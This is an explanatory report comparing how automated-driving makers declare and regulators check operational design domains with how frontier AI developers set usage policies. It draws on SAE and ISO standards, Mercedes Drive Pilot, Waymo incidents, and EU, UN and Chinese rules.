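# Declared limits of use in automated driving and frontier AI: who sets them, who checks them and how they could be enforced

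## What it means to declare where a system may be used

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, without a supervising driver. Its maker states in advance the conditions the system can work in, such as certain kinds of road, a top speed, certain weather, and perhaps a single district of a city. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. Some regulators look at these statements before a vehicle goes on sale, and others only afterwards.

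Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also set limits on use. They publish usage policies, describe intended uses in the documents that accompany a model, and sign contracts that narrow or widen what a particular customer may do. A scope claim is a developer's statement of the uses, users and conditions that it intends for a model or rules out. Usually nobody outside the company reviews it. Whether scope claims should carry the same regulatory weight as driving declarations depends a good deal on what a company asserts in each.

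### The operational design domain

The US Department of Transportation was already defining the term "operational design domain" (ODD) in 2016, according to *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (DGITM, 2022), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry. Most later work starts from the definition in *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of driving automation, maintained by the engineers' association SAE International. The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its example vehicles works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along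 one prescribed route and only by day. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables the maker lists, and it will work as designed only when all of them are within their limits at once.

The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives rules for writing down a system's operational design domain (ODD). Limits may depend on one another. For example, a system might have a maximum speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. The boundary has to be objective enough to test, and the standard calls for tests inside it, across it and outside it. The tests outside it are partly to confirm that the system will not start where it should not run.

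ISO also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions in the place where someone intends to deploy the system. If a rainy town buys a shuttle designed for dry roads, the town's conditions go beyond the shuttle's ODD, and the shuttle needs extra safety measures to cover the gap. ISO inconsistently describes the target domain as normally larger than the ODD in one paragraph and smaller in a later one. It also acknowledges that, in practice, no ODD will cover everything that can happen where the system runs.

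SAE International and ISO both leave the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) to the manufacturer, and SAE also has the manufacturer define the feature's proper use. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but a footnote in SAE's J3016 allows a manufacturer to set them for business reasons as well, such as revenue potential or the management of its own risk. An ODD that excludes snow may therefore mean that the car cannot drive in it, or only that the company chose not to take the risk.

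### Who watches the road

A driving feature needs a level of automation as well as an ODD. The levels, from 0 to 5, sort features by how they divide the work between person and machine. SAE International calls the combination of a level and an ODD a usage specification.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on. A Level 2 feature has an ODD like any other, but it is largely the driver's job to keep the feature inside it.

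At Level 3 the system monitors the road. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it but has to be ready to take over when the system issues a request, for instance because the motorway is about to end. At Level 4 the system also brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it cannot go on. This is a stable stop, such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. Whoever sits in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. Makers design features at both levels to track their ODD limits and not to engage outside them. Level 5 has no ODD limits.

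According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a driving automation system's level to express what it intended, and no test or set of tests could conclusively establish that level. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the user who is ready to take over, and a Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot drive is still Level 5. A buyer can therefore learn from the level what the manufacturer meant the car and the person each to do, but not how well the car does its part. ISO and SAE International jointly publish these definitions as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO lists as due for revision.

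### The vocabulary of AI use

A usage policy is a developer's published set of rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude models, including through another company's product. In an intended-use statement, the developer describes what a model is for, such as answering questions about software in English, without necessarily forbidding any use.

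The EU's AI Act has legal terms for some of these ideas, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. The closest to an intended-use statement is the "instructions for use", the information a provider gives a deployer about what the system is for and how to use it properly. A provider is roughly the company that puts the system on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's sales materials and statements. Because claims in sales materials count, the intended purpose is broader than an ODD. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve this purpose.

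Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company might sell a tool for summarising job applications, and recruiters in a hurry might use the summaries to decide whom to reject. The company did not intend this use but could have foreseen it. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change either definition, as the consolidated text of 27 July in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

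Both definitions concern an AI system, which is a product meant for some use. But the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to be built into many different products, so a company that sells such a model may have no single purpose to declare.

### Designed for, tested for, permitted for

A declaration about where a system may be used can contain up to three claims, and people often run them together.

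Declaring that a system may be used in certain conditions can mean three things. The first is that the system was *designed for* these conditions, which is a claim about intentions and engineering choices, and the maker is the authority on it. The second is that somebody *tested* the system *for* these conditions, so there are results that a sceptic could ask to see. The third is that use in these conditions is *permitted*, which describes a decision rather than the system. Someone with the standing to allow or forbid the use, such as a regulator, a road authority or a supplier under a contract, has allowed it.

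*1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, requires a maker to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A maker who cannot show this may have to restrict the conditions further, until the evidence covers them.

French law separates permission from design more clearly than the engineering standards do. DGITM explains that a decree of June 2021 distinguishes three terms. The functional design domain applies to the driving system in the vehicle. The technical design domain applies to a whole transport system, which includes the vehicles, roadside equipment and any control centre. The field of use names the particular routes or zones where that transport system runs, and it must comply with the technical design domain. Two towns could therefore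 run the same shuttle under different fields of use without changing its design. DGITM also notes that "ODD" can refer to any of the three, so someone reading a declaration quickly could confuse them.

An AI developer can change the permitted uses of a product without changing the product itself. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policy to bar tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, told organisations using AI that the tools would work as before and that people could still ask them for legal, medical and financial advice.

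### A motorway and a hiring decision

Take a Level 3 driving feature with a short ODD, made up here from the sorts of limit that appear in SAE International's examples:

> Fully access-controlled motorways, in daylight, at no more than 60 km/h.

Beside it, take a requirement from Anthropic's current policy, which the tracking site behind ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026. It covers employment among other fields, and so applies to a company that uses Claude to screen, rank or reject job candidates:

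> "A qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation"

The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the review must come before anyone acts on it. The company must also tell the candidate that it used AI.

In the motorway declaration, the maker claims little more than that it designed the feature for those roads, that light and those speeds. The declaration includes no test results, but it is specific enough for someone to test the feature against it, and a maker who follows ISO 34503 has to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes it lists. The declaration also doesn't give legal permission. The software will let the driver switch the feature on at 50 km/h on a sunny motorway, but a government decides whether that is legal.

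The hiring clause is nearly the reverse. In it, Anthropic permits a use on a condition, without claiming to have designed Claude for ranking candidates or to have measured how often Claude ranks them badly. In the same part of the policy, Anthropic warns that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also make permission conditional, banning the automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review.

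The conditions also differ in how they could be checked and enforced. The car can sense daylight, road type and its own speed, and a regulator could check the motorway limit by taking the car out at dusk and seeing what it does. The hiring clause depends on whether a qualified person in the customer's personnel department reads the ranking with any care. That happens after the output has left the model, so the regulator would have to visit the employer to check it.

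Some AI rules look more like an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Where a customer connects Claude to machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that any operating limits, such as speed, force or operating area, be enforced by the equipment itself or by a controller independent of the model's output. An inspector could test these limits because they are physical quantities. But the customer, who knows the machine, chooses the values, and Anthropic does not vouch for them.

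An AI model's permitted uses can also differ between customers at the same time, whereas a driving feature has only one ODD. OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions, and Anthropic may write different use restrictions into its contracts with certain government customers.

### Five questions about any declaration

In both fields, the company that sells the system usually writes the limits. But ISO provides for a city council to write its own ODD when it procures a driving service, in which case the buyer states what it needs before any seller states what its system can do. Companies can also revise their limits. The changelog under OpenAI's policies lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026.

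Countries differ in who reviews a vehicle's declared limits before anyone relies on them. Some authorities approve a vehicle type before sale (type approval), while others let the maker declare that the vehicle meets the rules and intervene only afterwards (self-certification). AI has a small precedent for prior review by a private company. OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications and wait for its approval. It dropped the wait in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead.

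At Levels 3 and 4, the driving software is supposed to keep the system within its limits while it is running. Anthropic uses safeguards that block some outputs, monitors use, and can suspend or terminate a customer's access. For a condition like the hiring review, it relies heavily on the customer to follow the policy, so the customer's role is closer to that of a Level 2 driver.

A fourth question is how an outsider could check the claim, which depends on the kind of claim. Checking a design claim requires design documents, checking a testing claim requires results that someone else can reproduce, and checking a permission requires records of what users did.

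Last, someone has to be responsible when a limit is breached. The driving levels do not assign that responsibility, because SAE International presents them as technical categories with no legal force. By contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers about legal advice partly to shift liability onto their users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. On that reading, a company that declares a limit on use is also saying who should be liable when someone crosses it.

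## How a driving domain is specified and enforced inside the vehicle

A car can stay inside its operational design domain (ODD) only if engineers turn the written limits into a test that software can run while the car is driving. They start by listing the conditions that matter, which ISO 34503 sorts into three branches. Scenery is the road and its surroundings, including junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. For each item in the taxonomy, called an attribute, the manufacturer states which values the system accepts.

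As an example of such a list, the table sorts some of the limits of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 motorway feature, under ISO's branches. The German limits come from TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*. The Californian limits come from the permit that the state's motor vehicle department announced for an earlier, slower version (California DMV, 2023).

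| Branch | Germany, approved December 2024 | California, 2023 permit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorway, right-hand lane | Designated highways; no city streets, construction zones or flooded roads |
| Environment | Above 4°C | Daylight; no heavy rain or heavy fog |
| Dynamic elements | A vehicle ahead; up to 95 km/h | Up to 40 mph (64 km/h) |

Dependencies between attributes, such as ISO's lower speed limit in rain, are harder to write down than the range of each attribute. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider some dependencies almost impossible to define beforehand, particularly those involving weather.

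### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts all this into mathematics. Suppose there are *n* attributes, and D₁ is the set of values the first can take, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. The operational domain (OD) is every possible combination of values:

> OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a list of statements about the attributes, such as "road type = motorway", joined by "and". The ODD is the set of combinations that make the whole specification true:

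> ODD = { x in OD : Spec(x) = true }

Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Three road types (motorway, regional and rural), with pedestrians present or absent, give six combinations, and only one satisfies the first two statements in the specification. Speed is continuous, so including it makes the number of combinations infinite, but the specification still has only three statements.

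Even this small example contains the kind of mismatch the mathematics is supposed to prevent. The English version allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, while the formula requires a speed below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 satisfies the English version but not the formula.

The notation also allows "not", so it can express a simple dependency. For example, a 40 km/h limit in rain is written as "not (rain and speed above 40)".

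Shakeri objects to ISO calling its list an ODD taxonomy. The list describes what any vehicle might encounter, whereas an ODD is specific to one vehicle and changes whenever the manufacturer changes the sensors or the design. So two manufacturers can use the same taxonomy and define very different ODDs.

While the car is moving, the software evaluates the specification on the current conditions. The car is inside its ODD exactly when Spec(current conditions) is true. But the software has only the sensors' estimate of those conditions. If the estimate is wrong, the car may keep driving itself through snow that is outside its ODD, or needlessly hand back control in clear weather. Shakeri leaves measurement error to later work.

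### Too many combinations to test

Writing a domain down takes a few lines, but testing all of it is usually impossible. Suppose a specification has ten attributes and engineers simplify each to five values. The number of combinations is

> 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At one minute per test, running them all nonstop would take more than 18 years. Two more attributes would multiply the total by 25. Each combination also describes a single moment, while problems often come from a sequence, such as rain starting just as the lane markings end.

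So engineers have to test a sample of the combinations. One standard shortcut is to cover every pair of values from different attributes. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all, but they can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun on a wet road behind a lorry. A manufacturer who reports having tested the ODD has tested a sample of it, and a reader of the results needs to know how the manufacturer chose that sample.

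### Limits drawn from data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead tried deriving it afterwards from records of the conditions a system has encountered.

In their method, each recorded condition becomes an anchor point surrounded by a bell-shaped zone of influence. A new condition gets a score between 0 and 1 from each anchor, depending on how near it is, and the method combines the scores as

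> total = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

If two anchors give 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-back records to set the threshold so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If they also have examples that must stay outside, the method shrinks the nearest zones until those examples score low enough.

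They tested this on artificial shapes and on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, but not on cars. The vertical component supplied 622,110 anchor points and the horizontal one 385,925. The true domain was available, so they could check a million sample conditions against it. More than 99% of the conditions the method admitted were inside the true domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of similar records, the method recognised only 59% of the allowed conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights had not covered large parts of the permitted space.

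The method did better at excluding holes inside the domain. The researchers marked off a forbidden region in the vertical data and compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of new points from the forbidden region. The data-derived domain included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the method was given examples from that region to exclude.

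The score also falls gradually, so a system could slow down or warn someone before reaching the threshold. But the score measures only how familiar conditions are, so thick fog would be inside the derived domain of a fleet that had often driven through it and avoided crashes by luck. Christensen and colleagues accept this, and offer the result as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). They have not tested what happens when conditions in service drift from those in the records.

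### Drive Pilot from activation to standstill

Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), which the company wrote before the feature went on sale, explains how the car enforces its domain. Before offering the feature, the software checks the route, the surroundings and the health of the system. If all three are in order, the driver can switch it on. The car then briefly adjusts its following distance and centres itself in the lane before taking over.

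A detailed map holds the fixed limits, such as which stretches of motorway qualify. The car locates itself on the map by satellite positioning with live corrections and, independently, by comparing the signs, poles and guardrails its sensors detect with those stored in the map. An error in one method should therefore show up as a disagreement with the other.

The car needs live sensing for weather and temporary roadworks. Dedicated sensors detect conditions such as a wet road, and the software also monitors how well the sensors are working. If lane markings disappear briefly, the car can follow the map, but a prolonged loss triggers a takeover request because visible markings are part of the ODD. The sound of an approaching emergency vehicle also triggers a takeover request.

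When Drive Pilot issues a takeover request, it turns the status display red, interrupts whatever the person is watching and uses sounds or vibration. It keeps driving in the meantime. If nobody responds in time, it slows to a controlled stop with the hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks the doors. A camera monitors the person throughout, because they must be awake to take over.

Mercedes-Benz calls the automatic stop "failure mitigation". At Level 3, the company still expects the person to choose the minimal risk condition, for example by steering onto the hard shoulder. Stopping automatically in a traffic lane limits the danger, but the car may still be an obstacle.

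The German update raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h, with prices starting at €5,950, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). For the 2026 S-Class in the United States, WardsAuto reports, Mercedes replaced it with a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise, while engineers work on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran) describes Drive Pilot as "temporarily scrapped". In April, S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop it from the updated S-Class and EQS, and reported that BMW was discontinuing its own eyes-off system, citing limited usefulness and frequent deactivation among the reasons. The hands-free motorway feature that Mercedes plans for American roads in spring 2027 will run at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways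 In 2027*, but drivers will have to supervise it.

A narrow driving domain is easier to defend, but it makes the system harder to sell. Buyers pay to be able to look away from the road, and each added condition creates another situation in which the software hands control back to them.

### Where the mechanism breaks

A specification may omit something important. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, any value of an omitted attribute is allowed, so a specification that leaves out smoke allows any amount of it. A manufacturer could instead forbid whatever the specification omits, but no specification covers everything on a public road, so a car that followed this rule strictly would rarely be able to drive.

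Declaring an attribute doesn't help if the car cannot measure it. If a manufacturer excludes smoke from the ODD of a car with no smoke detector, the test has no value to check. Monitoring the sensors' own performance partly helps, since thick smoke would probably degrade the camera image even if the software couldn't identify the cause.

Wrong estimates are harder to rule out, because the sensor is present and appears to be working. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through a safety argument for automated lorries travelling between depots. To establish that leaving the ODD creates no unreasonable risk, the maker has to show that the lorry classifies the conditions correctly, that it recognises when they breach the limits, and that this recognition triggers the manoeuvre to a safe state. The example measure for the first step is how often the lorry fails to detect snowfall.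 If it fails to detect heavy snow, it will keep driving even if the later steps work perfectly.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, points out that the limits set for a whole system may also differ from the limits of the data used to train its learned components. For example, an ODD might allow "daylight" when the training images include very little low winter sun. The car would then pass its own ODD check in conditions that its vision system was barely trained on.

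The last difficulty is that the software has to recognise the end of the domain early enough for a person to take over. If that person needs ten seconds to put down a book and take control, a car at 95 km/h travels about 264 metres in the meantime. The software can recognise a motorway exit on the map that far ahead, but it may not be able to do so for a fog bank or for cones that a road crew put out an hour ago. When it can't, the system has to drive for a while outside the conditions its maker designed it for, which is why Mercedes has Drive Pilot continue emergency manoeuvres until the car stops.

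Engineers can make the change at a limit less abrupt by having the system do less as it approaches. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews work on this kind of early degradation, including a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that when and how a vehicle stops after a fault affects safety.

Roadworks have been a persistent problem for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In July 2026 its cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways after a six-week recall, in which the company updated the software to handle closures and construction better (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). Less than four months later, California ordered them off the freeways after further encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

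The following day Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. A bystander could not have told which part of the mechanism had failed, if any, because a car that misjudges the depth of water looks much the same as one that correctly recognises a flood but stops in the wrong place.

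### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so by the company's own account they could handle this condition. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. This rule is cautious for one car at one junction, but it can cause delays when many cars send requests at once. In its January 2026 filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. From about 5 pm, they sent far more requests than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for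 them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dark signals caused at most 1,593 stops.

The city's evidence is less complete, but it includes consequences that a count of stops omits. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had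 suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear cars already in the road.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, and it exposes a gap in the membership test. Each car could check its own junction and correctly find a condition it was designed for, but there were too few people to respond to the cars' requests. Whether someone was available depended on how many other cars were requesting help at the same moment, which no sensor on an individual car measures. Stanford CIS similarly notes that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing the robotaxis that blocked one another.

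Ship designers have a broader concept that would cover this. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the "operational envelope" that Rødseth and colleagues proposed for ships. The envelope adds the human operators' abilities and the fallbacks to the ODD. A taxi fleet's envelope could include a maximum waiting time for remote help, and the company would start withdrawing cars when waits approached that limit.

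Waymo has since added an alert that monitors the whole fleet for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it leaves the software to make more decisions at junctions with dead signals without the human check that Waymo originally added as a precaution.

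## How regulators review the domains that carmakers declare

People outside a car company have reason to ask whether the limits it declares in a car's operational design domain (ODD) are sensible and whether the software keeps the car within them. The European Union and China use type approval, so an authority can refuse a vehicle before sale, while the US federal government relies on self-certification. Britain and California have added permissions specifically for automated driving.

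The regimes differ in how much evidence the maker must supply with its ODD, which tests an authority can demand, and what happens when the maker later wants to add faster roads or another city.

### A ceiling set in law

The UN's vehicle forum, where governments agree common technical rules, adopted Regulation 157 in 2020. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 motorway features like Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The regulation itself sets the outer limits of the domain. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version also limited speed to 60 km/h, but an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

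The maker declares its own limits within the legal ceiling, so Germany could approve Drive Pilot for 95 km/h. The ceiling means the authority doesn't have to judge ambitious claims about city streets, but governments have to renegotiate it whenever the technology can do more than it allows. They are still adjusting the regulation. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted changes on safety management and on switching the system on in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN working papers.

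### The European approval file

The EU applies Regulation 157 to Level 3 cars. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that need no driver. It covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two hubs, and parking a car automatically.

Within those uses, the manufacturer sets the ODD. The vehicle must be able to recognise conditions including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. This list gives every authority the same minimum set of conditions to ask about, but it does not include smoke. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving its ODD and come to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary.

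The maker prepares a file in three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A longer package describes the ODD, the sensors, the system's behaviour near its limits and its safety measures. The authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production ends. The third part, the most sensitive analysis, stays with the maker, who must show it to inspectors. Together, the documents must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk inside its declared ODD. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

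The authority then makes spot checks on the documents and the vehicle. It tests functions of its own choosing on a track, observes the vehicle in real traffic and simulates faults in individual units. It also checks critical scenarios, and the regulation's examples include reaching the ODD boundary and losing the remote operator. Losing the remote operator is close to what happened in the San Francisco power cut, although a test of one vehicle would not reveal a queue of requests from hundreds of vehicles.

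*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), non-binding guidance from the European Commission's research centre, describes how the maker and the authority divide this work. The maker carries out most of the tests. The authority agrees the test parameters and picks which tests to witness or conduct. It must do some physical testing, but it decides how much. If an ODD spans several countries, the maker must supply evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules in each country, but the authority doesn't have to test it in every one.

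Because the tests depend on the declared ODD, a maker can avoid some of them by declaring a narrower one. A scenario in the regulation's minimum set is not required if it lies outside the vehicle's ODD, so a town shuttle does not have to show that it can join a motorway. That seems fair as long as the shuttle stays off motorways. For untested conditions inside the ODD, the maker has to satisfy the authority with other evidence that the vehicle is safe.

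The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for automated parking in March, including a top speed of 30 km/h. In the tests, the car has to stop for the "smallest relevant object", which the carmaker specifies. The term means the smallest vulnerable road user that the system is able to detect and react to, so a system that could not detect a toddler might pass with a larger dummy.

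Other provisions make this less likely. The car must avoid every collision with a road user in its path, and the 2022 text calls for special attention to children and prams. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios within the ODD. Even so, someone at the authority has to notice that the declared object is too big.

As Ciuffo and colleagues read the regulation, the authority has to amend the approval when a maker adds a location to its ODD, possibly after more tests. OpenAI, by contrast, revises its usage policy on its own authority. A vehicle should need no further tests of its ability to drive in locations already in the approved ODD. But a national or local body that licenses transport services may ask an operator to show that the service as a whole is safe. *Type Approval for ADS* (2026) examines this wider set of rules because gaps between them could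 make deployment unworkable even for an approved vehicle.

The EU also caps registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 a year. Under the scheme that has let these vehicles onto the market since 2022, they are exempt from certain other approval rules only if they stay within this cap. The Commission chose automated parking as the first use to free from the cap.

### The UN method

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems from Level 3 upwards. Governments passed two identical sets of requirements in separate votes, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One set, Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China take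 part only in the 1998 agreement.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The record of that session is in the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

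In the **safety management audit**, an auditor examines the processes, responsibilities and training that the company uses to keep its system safe from design to retirement. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the authority checks, for example, that the safety policy sets out objectives, acknowledges the risks of the work and explains how the company involves its staff. The authority will later depend on the company's own test results and incident reports, so it needs some reason to trust the people who produce them. A company with good safety management could still build a car that responds wrongly to snow. The EU already requires a similar audit, with a certificate that lasts at most three years.

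The maker also has to show that its test methods are credible, whether it uses simulation, a track or public roads. A simulator that draws rain too faintly, for instance, would make a camera system look better than it is.

The safety case links the evidence to the ODD. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as consisting of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. If a maker claims that its lorry detects heavy snow, for example, the evidence would include detection rates from tests, and an assessor could ask whether those tests included wet snow at night. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which analyses the draft, calls the safety case the organising mechanism by which a maker shows that it has validated the system for its intended scope.

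It is harder to decide how much evidence is enough. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that would let an assessor judge coverage by operating environment, driving skills, type of scenario and traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that no single measure could establish coverage. It also proposed that makers test with people who resemble the expected users, not only with engineers. Both proposals are in working papers that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises.

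WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, objected to a sentence in the draft guidance because an operational design domain (ODD) does not define traffic behaviour. An ODD can specify that cyclists will be present, but not whether they tend to ride through red lights. A carmaker that moves a system to a city with the same roads and weather may therefore find that traffic behaves differently there, even though the system is still within its ODD as written.

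**Confirmatory tests** let the assessor check parts of the safety case that the maker has already built. The assessor chooses scenarios based on the feature, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, the tests can be virtual and can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

**In-service monitoring and reporting** continues after sale. The maker must report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, and the guidance supplies templates and thresholds. Crashes are too rare to be the only signal, so regulators are also looking for earlier signals. In October 2026 the Commission presented a test of two candidate signals on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary human driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883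 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising for human driving, but the Commission has not yet extended the work to field data.

A British paper from September sets out three options for what to record when monitoring a vehicle that has left its ODD.

The drafters put off defining a common way to describe ODDs. Their May 2026 list of topics missing from the first version includes an "ODD description taxonomy". Without a shared taxonomy, one maker can declare "light rain" while another gives a limit in millimetres per hour, and two authorities may ask for different amounts of detail. Makers could use the taxonomy in ISO 34503, but the UN has not settled on one of its own.

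The omission matters more under the 1958 agreement, because countries have to accept each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on assessors' competence would bind countries that accept an approval, Britain replied that they would bind only the authority that grants it. A country that accepts an approval may therefore have to rely on a safety case written around an ODD that it would have described differently.

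Governments have begun the next phase of work, which will include at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper proposes considering what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive. GRVA sent a fuller guidance document to the forum's November session, and authorities and carmakers can compare interpretations at a new series of workshops.

### China, Britain and the United States

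China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It covers Levels 3 and 4 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told GRVA that the standard builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

One of these affects what happens at the edge of the domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the standard, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Drive Pilot, which stops automatically in a traffic lane, would probably not meet this requirement. Since 2021, carmakers in China have also needed the industry ministry's approval to add or update automated driving functions through software, which would include widening the domain.

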